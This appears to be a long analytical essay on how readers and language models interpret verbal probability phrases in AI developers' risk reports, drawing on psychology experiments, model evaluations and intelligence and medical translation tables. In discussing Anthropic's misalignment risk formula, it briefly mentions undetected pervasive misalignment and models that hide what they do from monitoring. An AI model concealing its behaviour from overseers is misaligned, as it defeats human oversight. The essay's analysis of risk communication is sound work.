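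Words also seem to discourage people more than equivalent numbers do. In four experiments with 1,771 participants in total, people read a hypothetical financial expert's forecast in either words or numbers. When the probability was low, they read the forecast more pessimistically in words (such as "unlikely") than in numbers (such as "25% chance"). This gap didn't appear for high probabilities, where words and numbers both point towards the event happening. Participants inferred a recommendation from whether the phrase pointed towards or away from the event, and this inference statistically accounted for the effect of the wording on their decisions.

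"Unlikely" is discouraging when it describes a profit and reassuring when it describes a disaster, and in both cases people can take it as advice not to act. Mandel and Irwin consider such implicit advice a problem for intelligence analysts, who are supposed to inform policy without advocating for particular policies. A company that wants to sell its model has less claim to neutrality than those analysts do.

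A reader can think a disaster is more likely and still prepare less for it. Suppose a reader would normally prepare for a disaster at any probability above 10%, but "unlikely" sounds so much like advice to do nothing that it raises that threshold to 25%. If the severity of the outcome lifts the reader's estimate from 15% to 20%, the reader still does nothing. With the phrase "a small chance", the same reader would have prepared at 15%. An experimenter who asked only for a probability estimate would conclude that severe outcomes make people more cautious.

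Nobody seems to have tried the "because" test on developers' wording, but readers can try it themselves.

| Phrase | A reason that sounds natural after it | Probable direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | Because monitoring would catch it | Towards safety |
| "The risk is very low" | Because the model is well behaved | Towards safety |
| "Not negligible" | Because the monitoring has gaps | Towards harm |
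| "Cannot rule out" | Because the model passed every test of this skill | Towards harm |

By this test, "very low" is reassuring and "not negligible" is worrying. Their order may matter, since English speakers tend to hear the part after "but" as the main point. For example, "the operation is painful but short" is more encouraging than "the operation is short but painful". Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" would then be more worrying than "not negligible but very low", even though both describe the same probability.

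These findings may not apply fully to catastrophes, because developers' estimates for them probably lie at the lowest end of the probability scale. In the exam sentences, positive and negative phrases didn't differ reliably at that level. Even the positive phrases pointed mainly towards the event not happening when the probability was low. "An extremely small chance" may therefore be nearly as reassuring as "extremely unlikely".

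The players also imagined that a community had stayed put because of a forecast and that a landslide had then killed many people. They blamed the forecaster more, and trusted the next forecast less, if the forecast had used a negative phrase, even though they had found most of the negative phrases more useful while playing. A developer that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" might likewise be blamed more and trusted less after an accident, even if its estimate had been reasonable.

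### Which catastrophe does the reader imagine?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers named an event and asked for a number. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, gave people the numbers and asked which event a word such as "possible" should describe. Fifty participants saw a chart showing that a sample of laptop batteries had lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, with most in the middle. They then completed sentences such as "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". Other questions were about weight lost on a diet and how much jeans shrank.

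How people interpreted "possible" depended on the task. Between 73% and 77% of participants completed the "possible" sentence with the highest value on the chart. In earlier research with similar charts, only 5–10% of the batteries had lasted that long. But when 43 students did the usual task, estimating the probability a speaker means by saying it is "possible" for a battery to last three hours, their average answer was 53%.

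The participants' choice of modifiers helps explain this. They could add "at least", "around", "exactly" or "up to", and between 72% and 80% added "up to" after "possible", so they seem to have used "possible" to mark a maximum. Juanchich and colleagues report that participants also usually chose values at the top of the range for "unlikely". People can therefore use both words for the same extreme outcome, even though they assign them quite different probabilities.

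A sentence such as "catastrophic outcomes are unlikely" doesn't specify the size of the catastrophe or its probability, so readers have to supply both. Harm is like battery life in that larger values include smaller ones. A disaster that kills a million people has also killed a thousand, just as a battery that lasts three hours has also lasted two. If readers interpret "unlikely" as they did with the batteries, many will think of the worst disaster on the scale.

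Suppose a developer privately has the following estimates for the coming year:

| Deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 50 | 3% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.3% |
| More than 100 million | 0.01% |

The developer writes that a catastrophe is "very unlikely", meaning the outcome in the first row. A reader who imagines the outcome in the last row may agree and give it a tiny probability. The two seem to share a view, but the reader has learned almost nothing about an accident that kills a few hundred people, which is 300 times as likely as the outcome the reader imagined. In practice, this is the opposite of a severity effect, because the reader thinks of a worse outcome than the developer did and comes away less worried about the one the developer meant.

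The same habit may affect how people read Anthropic's warning to investors that its technology "could" pose an existential risk. Juanchich and colleagues cite research in which people paired "can" with "up to" and "will" with "at least". A reader who treats "could" like "can" will think the warning describes the worst that might happen, while one who takes it to mean roughly an even chance will think the company has contradicted its "low" rating.

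The battery study did not involve a catastrophe, and its participants could see from a chart that the top value was rare. No such chart exists for AI, and a developer's definition of catastrophe may narrow the range of outcomes that readers consider.

### Several labels in one argument

The August 2026 risk report is harder for readers to interpret because Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk multiplies several quantities that the company describes only in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that there is severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about, and considers any resulting catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

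Two readers can accept both phrases and reach very different conclusions. The harm is the same for both in this example, so the results are percentages of the full harm:

| | "Very unlikely" | Share not prevented | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Second reader | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The second reader's expected harm is more than eight times the first's, although neither reads either phrase in an unusual way. Their first figures differ by a factor of 5 and their second by a factor of about 1.7, and these factors multiply. A longer chain of phrases could make the gap even larger.

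The phrase "somewhat likely to be mitigated" also has to be turned into a share of harm, and this isn't straightforward. Suppose it means a 70% chance of mitigation. If mitigation prevents all the harm, 30% remains on average. If it prevents only half, the remaining share is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%

which more than doubles the product.

Mowshowitz accepted the first phrase but rejected the second. He argued that a company is unlikely to have contained pervasive misalignment that it never detected. He also remarked that "somewhat likely" is "not that likely". A reader who agrees with him might put the unprevented share at 80%. Multiplying that by the first reader's figure for "very unlikely" gives 1.6%.

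His objection exposes a trap in multiplying labels. The share of harm prevented has to be the share in the situation where the misalignment exists. A reader who thinks of how well the safeguards work in general will get the wrong answer if the same weakness both hides the misalignment and defeats the safeguards. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the company's monitoring is sound and a 10% chance that it is poor:

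| Monitoring | Chance of misalignment | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (90%) | 1% | 25% |
| Poor (10%) | 11% | 75% |

On average, the chance of misalignment is 2% and the unprevented share is 30%, exactly the first reader's figures. Multiplying the averages gives 0.6%. But the correct calculation treats the two situations separately:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.75 ≈ 1.05%

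The answer is nearly twice as high because most of the danger comes from the unlikely case where everything goes wrong together. Something like this applies to the August report. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledged many of its other claims would fail if its models turned out to be good at hiding what they do. A reader can't tell from the labels on the separate claims how strongly those claims depend on one another.

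Most readers won't multiply the probabilities. Some may form an overall impression that lies between the labels, much as the students in the base-rate experiments seemed to average a word with what they knew about the event. That impression would be too high, because the product of two probabilities is never larger than either of them. A reader who averaged the first reader's 2% and 30% would get 16%, about 27 times the product of 0.6%. Whether people read risk reports this way is speculation, since nobody has tested readers on such a chain of phrases.

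Severity could make the problem worse, because a reader who fears underestimating the danger would shift every label in the same direction, assuming a higher chance of misalignment and giving safeguards less credit. Ordinary disagreement partly cancels when someone reads one word high and another low. If the fearful reader raised both the chance of misalignment and the share that safeguards fail to prevent by a third, the product would rise by 78%. Anthropic's formula already includes expected harm as a separate factor, so this reader would be counting it more than once.

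### How much does a few percentage points matter?

A sceptic could accept every experiment so far and still doubt that the severity effect deserves much attention. In the island experiments, severity shifted readings much less than readers ordinarily differed from one another, so a developer could predict a reading far better from who the reader is than from how bad the outcome is.

The sceptic is right about individuals, but a shift in the average still matters to a company or government that addresses thousands of people, because averaging largely cancels personal differences but not a shared shift. Public pressure for regulation, for instance, depends on many readers. But lack of precedent and negative wording may shift the same audience in the opposite direction, so the net effect could be close to zero or negative.

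A better reply is that even a few percentage points would be a huge increase for an event whose probability is well below 1%. But this holds only if severity adds the same number of points however low the initial estimate, which nobody has tested. If severity instead raises every estimate by a third, it would add less than a third of a percentage point here, and the sceptic would clearly be right.

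A third possibility, suggested by the theory of asymmetric loss, is that a cautious reader raises their estimate. "Very low" is vague enough to allow a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 250. This change is tiny in percentage points but would matter a great deal to anyone comparing the two dangers.

Both sides of this argument also assume that the reader's estimate starts below 1%, which is doubtful given how people read these phrases on their own. The pooled reading of "very unlikely" is about 12%, and the median for "highly unlikely" in the quiz was 5%. If a developer believes that a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance and calls it "highly unlikely", the median reading of the phrase alone is 500 times the developer's estimate. Adding a third for severity raises that to about 670 times, so most of the gap would remain without the severity effect.

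## Do language models use and read these words as people do?

Newer language models give numbers for single words that are close to people's averages. No published experiment seems to have varied severity alone, so it is still unknown whether the models' reading of a word changes with the severity of the outcome.

The question matters because many people will never read a risk report and will instead ask a language model to summarise it, or ask how likely an AI catastrophe is. Reviewers may also use a model to check the wording of a draft report. To summarise a hedge, a model has to interpret the developer's phrase and then choose another, and the meaning can shift at both steps. Suppose a developer writes "very unlikely" for a chance of 2%. A model that takes the phrase to mean 12%, as people do on average, might paraphrase it as "unlikely", which a typical reader will take to mean about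 18%. The reader's figure is then nine times the developer's, even though no one has used a word in an unusual way.

Readers can also misread a probability word when a model helps to write the document. USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* gives the example of an AI-assisted briefing that describes a geopolitical event as "likely" to escalate. Policymakers might read "likely" as a 60% chance when the system's estimate was closer to 80%.

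### Single words with no outcome attached

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that GPT-4 and 123 people assigned to 17 expressions. GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of them. The medians were 10 percentage points apart for "unlikely" and 15 for "likely". There was no reliable difference for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

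Petridis and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model rated each of 11 expressions ten times, using whole numbers from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

The models' numbers were mostly somewhat higher than people's, for both positive words and negative ones such as "unlikely". The rise was larger for negative words, but only by 2.1 points on average, with a median of 0.9, and the difference was not statistically significant when the models had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues describe a systematic upward bias for negative expressions in their abstract, which sounds as if the problem is particular to negative words. In the body of the paper they call the extra rise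 suggestive, which is more accurate.

If a model attaches a higher probability to a word than people do, it can make a risk seem too low when it writes and too high when it reads. If the model uses "unlikely" for 20% and its user takes the word to mean 15%, the user will underestimate the risk. If the model reads a developer's "unlikely" as 20% when the developer meant 15%, it will pass on a number that is too high.

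Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. A model that calls 12% "unlikely" and then puts "unlikely" at 20% has an error of eight points. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is what a model would get by answering 50 every time.

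The test used only whole numbers, so it could not detect whether a model distinguishes one chance in a thousand from one in a million.

Medical terms give a better idea of how models read words for rare events. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten terms. For mild conditions, the models' average for "unlikely" was 19.2%, close to people's 17.7%, and their average for "rare" was 4.2%. The European Commission recommends "rare" for side effects that affect at most one person in 1,000 (Vanderbilt Health, *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic*, 2026). A patient who asks a chatbot about a leaflet that follows this guidance could get a figure more than forty times too high. People's average for "rare" is even higher, at 10%, so the chatbot's figure would still be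 closer than the patient's own guess.

The percentage a language model gives for "low risk", the developers' usual label, can depend heavily on which event the question names. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, GPT-4 put "low risk" at 10% for a headache as a side effect but at 85% for investments increasing in value. GPT-4's explanation was that a low-risk investment will probably do well, which is a sensible reading. Someone who asks a model to turn a developer's "low risk" into a percentage should therefore specify the event whose probability they want.

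### The model's own view of the claim

To interpret a hedge correctly, a reader has to work out how likely the writer thinks something is, regardless of the reader's own view. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 94 people and ten models. They read sentences in which, for example, Maria believes it is "likely" that her boss has two pets, and estimated the probability Maria had in mind. Seven of the ten models agreed with the human group's answers better than a typical person did.

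The researchers then switched from pets to general knowledge, such as the capital of Peru. The truth of a statement should not have mattered, because the question was still about the speaker's view. But six of the better models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap for "possible" was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap overall. In a repeat with 400 more statements, based on school science questions, every model but one showed the bias.

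The bias also affected the models' writing. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a headline about scientists who thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change, and it wrote that the scientists "conclude" this. When the scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination raised the chance of autism, the headline said the study "suggests" a "possible link". The weaker headline reports the scientists' view less accurately, though many editors would welcome it because the claim about vaccines is false.

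A model summarizing a risk report could make the same mistake. If its training has led it to treat AI catastrophe as far-fetched, it might change "not negligible" to "negligible". A model with the opposite tendency might turn "cannot rule out" into a warning. Belem and colleagues tested models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The newer results from Petridis and colleagues don't settle whether current models make this mistake, because the words they tested had no speaker or claim attached.

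There is some evidence about what newer models assume when nobody gives them a probability. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the chance of the opposite. Their score, slightly rearranged, is

skew = P(good outcome) + P(bad outcome) − 100

Positive scores are labeled optimistic and negative ones pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7. But the formula doesn't justify those labels, because it treats good and bad outcomes identically. A model that gives a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing scores +10, and so does a more pessimistic model that gives a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing. A model that always gives 90% to the good outcome and 10% to the bad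 one scores zero. The scores show that the models' probabilities don't add up to 100%, but not whether the models underestimate disasters.

Cho and Koshiyama also found that every model repeated the base rate exactly when the scenario included it. Without a base rate, GPT-5.4's estimates were about 20 points higher after one sentence of favourable background than after one sentence of unfavourable background, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were about 26 points higher. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a founder's ten years of experience is evidence that a company will succeed. But the results suggest that the text around a hedge could affect a model's estimate far more than severity affected people's estimates in the island experiments.

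### Does a hedge show how sure the model is?

When a user asks a model for its view of a catastrophic risk, the model's hedge may be the only sign of how firm that view is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such hedges are informative. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets, then asked the same questions again and counted how often the new answers contradicted the first. They treated a model as confident if it rarely contradicted itself. For each model, they calculated the average confidence of the answers that used each hedge, such as "I think".

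This allows a model to use words in its own way. If one model always uses "perhaps" when its confidence is high, a user could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan found that models mostly fail to be even this consistent. The averages for different hedges were close together, and they changed from one subject to another. With GPT-5, the average for a hedge was off by 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, for new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 for questions from other datasets.

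Models ranked their hedges fairly consistently across subjects, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. A user can therefore learn something from whether this model hedged, but not much from which hedge it used.

The absence of a hedge is only weak evidence that a model's answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), about three-quarters of models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones.

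In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan and colleagues had models answer questions using phrases from a list, then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was right. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" came out at 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and "likely" came out at zero, compared with 0.655 for people.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that GPT-4o uses the words quite differently from people. They aren't the answers GPT-4o would give if asked what "likely" means, and they may not be probabilities. The 11 values in the published comparison run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and every one is a multiple of 1/31 to three decimal places. This suggests that the researchers stretched a narrower set of scores to fill the scale. If so, the zero for "likely" only means that it had the lowest score. Nor do the figures show that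 GPT-4o's "very likely" means 35.5%. The ranking is still odd, because GPT-4o's results put "I think" above "very likely", which people consider much stronger.

All these studies concern confidence in answers to factual questions, which is different from the probability of a future event. A model that gives a catastrophe a 1% chance every time somebody asks is consistent, but its estimate may still be wrong.

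A summary of a risk report may need to convey both the level of a risk and how uncertain that level is. Anthropic, for example, rated novel weapons a "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates and had them choose one phrase for the likelihood and another for the uncertainty. They scored how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers, with 1 as the best score. GPT-5.4 got 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty. A different measure of uncertainty raised the second score to 0.57. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the numbers were. A model summarizing Anthropic's rating might therefore report the risk as "low" without conveying that the uncertainty is "substantial".

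Asking a model for a number instead of words doesn't necessarily help. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. When the clues left two boxes open, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases if it answered in words such as "might", and in 80% if it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Larger models may do better.

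### A severity test for models

Jackson and colleagues came closest to testing severity. They varied how serious the patient's condition was and how anxious the question sounded. The odds that a model would give no number were about three times as high for severe conditions. When the researchers insisted on a number, the answers changed significantly with severity or anxious wording in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term. This result doesn't separate the effects of severity and anxious wording or show whether the numbers rose or fell. Base rates may also explain some of the change, as they may in much of the medical research on people.

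Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested models' choice of words in six settings, from catastrophic floods and cancer to restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights. They found no systematic effect of the stakes on the models' scores. But the scores depend mainly on whether a model uses stronger words for higher probabilities within each setting. A model that always chose a stronger word for a flood than for a restaurant with the same probability would score about the same as one that didn't. GPT-5.4 provides better evidence because it settled on a single phrase for each level of probability, largely regardless of the setting. That suggests little or no severity effect in its choice of words, at least for probabilities of 5% (the lowest tested) and above.

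An experiment that varied only severity would be easy to run. The simplest design would adapt Harris and Corner's island scenario. A model would read that scientists consider a rise in sea level "unlikely". The rise would destroy the island in one version and leave it safe in the other. The model would see each version in a new conversation and state the probability of the rise that it thinks the scientists had in mind.

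A few precautions would make the result more useful:

- The experimenter should ask separately for the model's own estimate, since the findings of Belem and colleagues suggest that a model may confuse it with the scientists' view.
- The model should be free to answer with decimals or odds, so that it can express probabilities far below 1%.
- Most of the scenarios should be new, because a model may have met the island experiment in its training data and simply repeat the published result.
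- Some scenarios should have several levels of harm. A dam could fail above an empty valley, a village or a city, which would show whether the effect keeps growing.

The experimenter would also need many scenarios. Asking 50 people about one island gives 50 separate readings, but asking one model 50 times may give the same answer 50 times. Suppose the experimenter writes 50 pairs of scenarios, and the severe version raises the model's number by four points on average, with a standard deviation of ten points between pairs. The standard error is

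10 / √50 ≈ 1.4 points

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, which is enough to show an effect. The same scenarios could test "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" in turn. That would show whether severity adds a fixed number of points to a model's reading or multiplies it, a question that nobody has answered for people either.

Finding the effect in a language model wouldn't explain why people show it. A model loses nothing by underestimating a flood, and it could have learned the pattern from human writing without having any of the motives that psychologists propose.

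Even if tests found no severity effect in models, models could still mislead users. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues that models should imitate human habits to some degree when they communicate uncertainty. A model reading a risk report shouldn't imitate the severity effect, because its task is to find out what the developer meant. But when a model writes for a person, it has to allow for how that person will read a word like "unlikely". If a catastrophe makes the word sound like 20% to the user, a model that uses it to mean 15% will mislead them.

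## Do numeric translation tables fix the problem?

A translation table elsewhere in the document helps very little because most readers don't consult it. Printing the numeric range beside the word works much better, and a range without the word works at least as well. It is still unknown whether any of these remedies removes the severity effect, because the experiments mostly measured whether readers' estimates fell within the intended range, and an estimate can change considerably and still fall within that range.

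To use a table, a writer estimates a probability and writes the phrase listed for the range that contains it. In NATO's table for intelligence reports, the phrase for 10–40% is "unlikely", so an analyst who gives an event a 30% chance calls it "unlikely". A reader with the same table can tell that the estimate was between 10% and 40%, but not that it was 30%.

### No two tables match

Organisations mostly write their own tables, so the same word covers different ranges:

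| Phrase | UN climate panel | US intelligence | NATO | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | Above 66% | 55–80% | 60–90% | 55–70% |
| "Unlikely" | Below 33% | 20–45% | 10–40% | 15–20% |
| "Very" or "highly unlikely" | Below 10% | 5–20% | Below 10% | Below 10% |

The British column comes from *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015), which found that the American and British tables disagreed on every phrase. The British table also had gaps. An analyst who put an event at 22% had no phrase for it, because "unlikely" stopped at 20% and the next phrase, "realistic possibility", covered 25% to 50%. "Realistic possibility" now officially means 40–50% in Britain, so anyone reading an old report needs the table that applied when it was written.

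The climate panel's ranges overlap, which misleads even specialists. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities* that the panel's "likely" means everything from 66% to 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, list "likely" as 66–90%, which is the natural reading when "very likely" starts at 90%.

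*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the European Commission's table for medicine leaflets, which uses a different scale. A side effect is "common" if it affects 1–10% of patients, "uncommon" if it affects 0.1–1%, and "rare" if it affects 0.01–0.1%. A 5% chance is thus "common" in a leaflet and "very unlikely" in a climate report. Each usage makes sense in its own field, since 5% is a lot for a side effect. An AI developer that adopted a table would also adopt that field's idea of what is normal. None of these five tables has an entry for "low risk", because they cover only likelihood.

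The tables also assume a single event that either happens or doesn't. Teigen and colleagues ran six studies, with 2,228 participants in total, on what people mean by a "likely" amount. In the first, one group saw a bell curve of the possible costs of a Norwegian road and completed the sentence "Likely costs will be between … and …". A second group did the same for "most likely" costs. Both groups gave ranges about £45 million wide. If "likely" meant a probability of at least 60%, as in the tables, the "likely" range should have been wider than the "most likely" range, which can be as narrow as a single value. In the later studies, people called the middle part of a distribution "likely" even when they could see that its probability was low.

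This matters for a risk report because harm is often an amount, such as a death toll. A developer who writes that an accident's "likely" death toll is 10,000 to 20,000 may mean only that this range is the most typical one, even if its probability is only 20%. A reader who looks up "likely" in a table will take the probability to be at least 55%.

### A separate table, a bracket or a number alone

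David Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's table on sentences from its own reports. In their 2009 experiment, as Mandel and Irwin describe it, one group got no guidance, another could consult the table at any time, and a third saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the authors had in mind. The third group agreed with the panel most often and gave narrower ranges than the others. Budescu and colleagues found the same advantage in 2012 and in 2014, when they extended the work to 24 countries and 17 languages.

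Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with the American intelligence table and 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Everyone read eight statements from real intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. One group could click a link to the table, and another could hover over the phrase to see its range. A third saw the range in brackets, and a fourth saw only the words.

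Mandel and Irwin added a format that the other studies had left out, a numeric range with no word. They showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States the NATO table and then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. In the forecast, an analyst judged it "unlikely" or "likely" that half of them would die or, in another version, survive. Participants saw this probability as the word alone, the word with its range, or the range alone.

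The share of best estimates inside the intended range was as follows:

| Experiment | No guidance | Separate table | Word and range | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2012 | 21% | 19% | 30% | – |
| Budescu and colleagues, 2014 | – | 27% | 40% | – |
| Wintle and colleagues | 59% | 64% | 82% | – |
| Mandel and Irwin | – | 40% | 69% | 69% |

Levels can't be compared across rows, because some tables are closer to ordinary usage than others. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, 59% of answers fell in the American ranges when people had no guidance. The climate panel's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than most people's, so readers miss them more often. The comparison within each row is more useful. Moving the range from a separate table into the sentence raised the share of answers within the range by 11 to 29 percentage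 points.

Separate tables fail partly because people don't open them. In the 2014 experiment, participants clicked on the link only one time in eight. Even with clear instructions from Wintle and colleagues, only 47% of the people with a link ever used it, on average for two of the eight statements. But even people who had opened the table at least once matched the official ranges less closely than people who saw brackets. Wintle and colleagues measured the match as overlap, the part that the reader's range and the official range share, as a percentage of the total span of the two. If a reader gives 1–15% for "very unlikely" and the table gives 5–20%, they share 10 points out of 19, or 53%. The average overlap was 44% for people who had opened the table at least once and 66% for those who saw brackets.

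Most of Mandel and Irwin's participants did badly when the forecast contained only a word, even though they had read the table moments earlier. The median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Some people seem to have used 50% to mean "I don't know". In the word-only group, 37% answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw the word with its range and 6% of those who saw only the range. The researchers gave some of the word-only group a version of the table that listed the five phrases in order without numbers. Their best estimates were no worse than those of the rest of the group, so the ranges in the table made almost no difference.

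Among participants who saw only a numeric range, such as "a 10%–40% chance", 31% gave a probability outside it, even though they only had to pick a number within it. About a fifth of all participants gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest values. Some of them were probably not paying attention. Better wording can't fix inattention, so the 69% who answered within the range may be close to the most that any format could have achieved in that experiment.

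Mandel and Irwin would drop words such as "likely" and give only the numbers. They argue that readers can mistake the range in brackets for the writer's uncertainty about the event, when it only defines the word. Under the NATO table, an analyst who is confident that the chance lies between 60% and 65% would have to write "likely (60–90%)" and would appear far less sure. Ho and colleagues would keep the word but let the writer narrow the range, so that "very likely" could come with 90–95% where the evidence is good. Either change would solve this particular problem, because the numbers would then describe the event.

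Analysts can get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores to its probability words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first because they thought the scores would look like scientific measurements. Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that they came to accept the scores and that the scores made people pay more attention to the judgments.

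### Fitting the table to its readers

Another approach is to base the table on how readers already understand the phrases. Ho and colleagues asked more than 300 Americans what the climate panel's four main phrases meant to them, and set each boundary where the next phrase began to fit better. They tried this with people's best estimates and with membership functions, which describe how well a phrase fits each probability. The membership functions worked better, and put "very unlikely" at 0–15% and "unlikely" at 15–40%.

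They then checked the new ranges against the answers of British and Australian readers. The new ranges contained 50% of the British best estimates, compared with 27% for the panel's ranges, and 45% of the Australian ones, compared with 25%, even though these readers could consult the panel's table. The researchers also built a table from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British analysts. Its ranges contained 79% of the British analysts' judgments, compared with 53% for the American table and 56% for the British one. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the American table than to their own.

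The researchers achieved these gains by moving the table's boundaries to fit the answers readers had already given, so the gains don't mean that anybody understood the sentences better. This is a sensible way to design a table because people have less to unlearn. But a writer who adopts the new table has to change words, for instance by calling an event with a 12% chance "very unlikely" instead of "unlikely".

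A table like this also fits only the kind of outcome its designers asked about. Ho and colleagues recommend a separate table for each field, since people may read "unlikely" differently for a simple painkiller than for an experimental treatment of a deadly disease. If severity shifts readings, a table built from people's answers about the climate, or about words shown without context, would be slightly inaccurate for catastrophes.

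Phrases for low probabilities are the hardest to match to a table's numbers. On average, the Canadian analysts matched "remote chance" to 23%, although the American table puts it at 1–5%. They put "very unlikely" a little lower, at 19%. Their answers varied widely, so a few unusual ones may have raised these averages. But the analysts were professionals taking an intermediate intelligence course.

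### Side effects of medicines

Medicine leaflets are the best test of what happens when a table assigns words to much smaller probabilities than people expect. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, gave 120 patients a written statement about one side effect of their statins. Half read a word from the European table and half read a number. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the results in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of 27 studies:

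| Side effect | Stated rate | Average estimate after the word | Average estimate after the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

On average, patients who read "rare" overestimated the risk 450-fold, and those who read "0.04%" overestimated it about 50-fold. But a few confused readers can dominate an average when the probability is very small, so the typical patient who read "0.04%" may have understood the number correctly. Each group had about 30 patients, so if 29 had answered 0.04% and one had answered 60%, the average would have been about 2%. A median would be more informative.

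Büchter and colleagues pooled ten other trials and also found that people who read the words gave higher estimates than people who read the corresponding numbers, by about 35 percentage points for "common" and 10 for "rare". People who read the numbers also overestimated the probability, but by less. In the trials that reported how many of them gave the correct probability, the share ranged from 9% to 50%.

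European guidance now combines words and numbers, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)". Whether this raises or lowers the perceived risk depends on what it replaces. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* compared "very common" alone with "very common, 40 out of 100". Adding the number lowered the average estimate from 75% to 54%, much closer to the stated 40%.

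Adding a word to a number can raise people's estimates of a risk. In a trial with 339 people, summarised by Yang and colleagues, the combined format led to higher estimates than the number alone for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel. Four of the differences were statistically significant. Peter Knapp, one of the researchers, cautioned in a University of York announcement that this was a single study of one medicine. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* covers two comparisons of this kind, one with mixed results and one with no evidence of a difference.

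Mandel and Irwin found no harm in keeping the word. The most likely reason for the difference is that NATO's "unlikely (10–40%)" pairs a word with a range that most people already think fits it, whereas "common (up to 1 in 10)" uses a word that people take to mean something like 40% or 50%. When the word and the number conflict, readers seem to settle on an estimate between them. A developer who wrote "very unlikely (less than 1 in 10,000)" would create the same conflict, since people on average put "very unlikely" at about 12%, so the number would probably work better alone.

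Exact figures may also work better than ranges. *Perceived risk of tamoxifen side effects* (Knapp, Gardner and colleagues, 2010) compared the two in a trial with 134 people. According to Yang and colleagues, people who saw exact figures gave more accurate estimates for two of the four side effects and for the overall risk.

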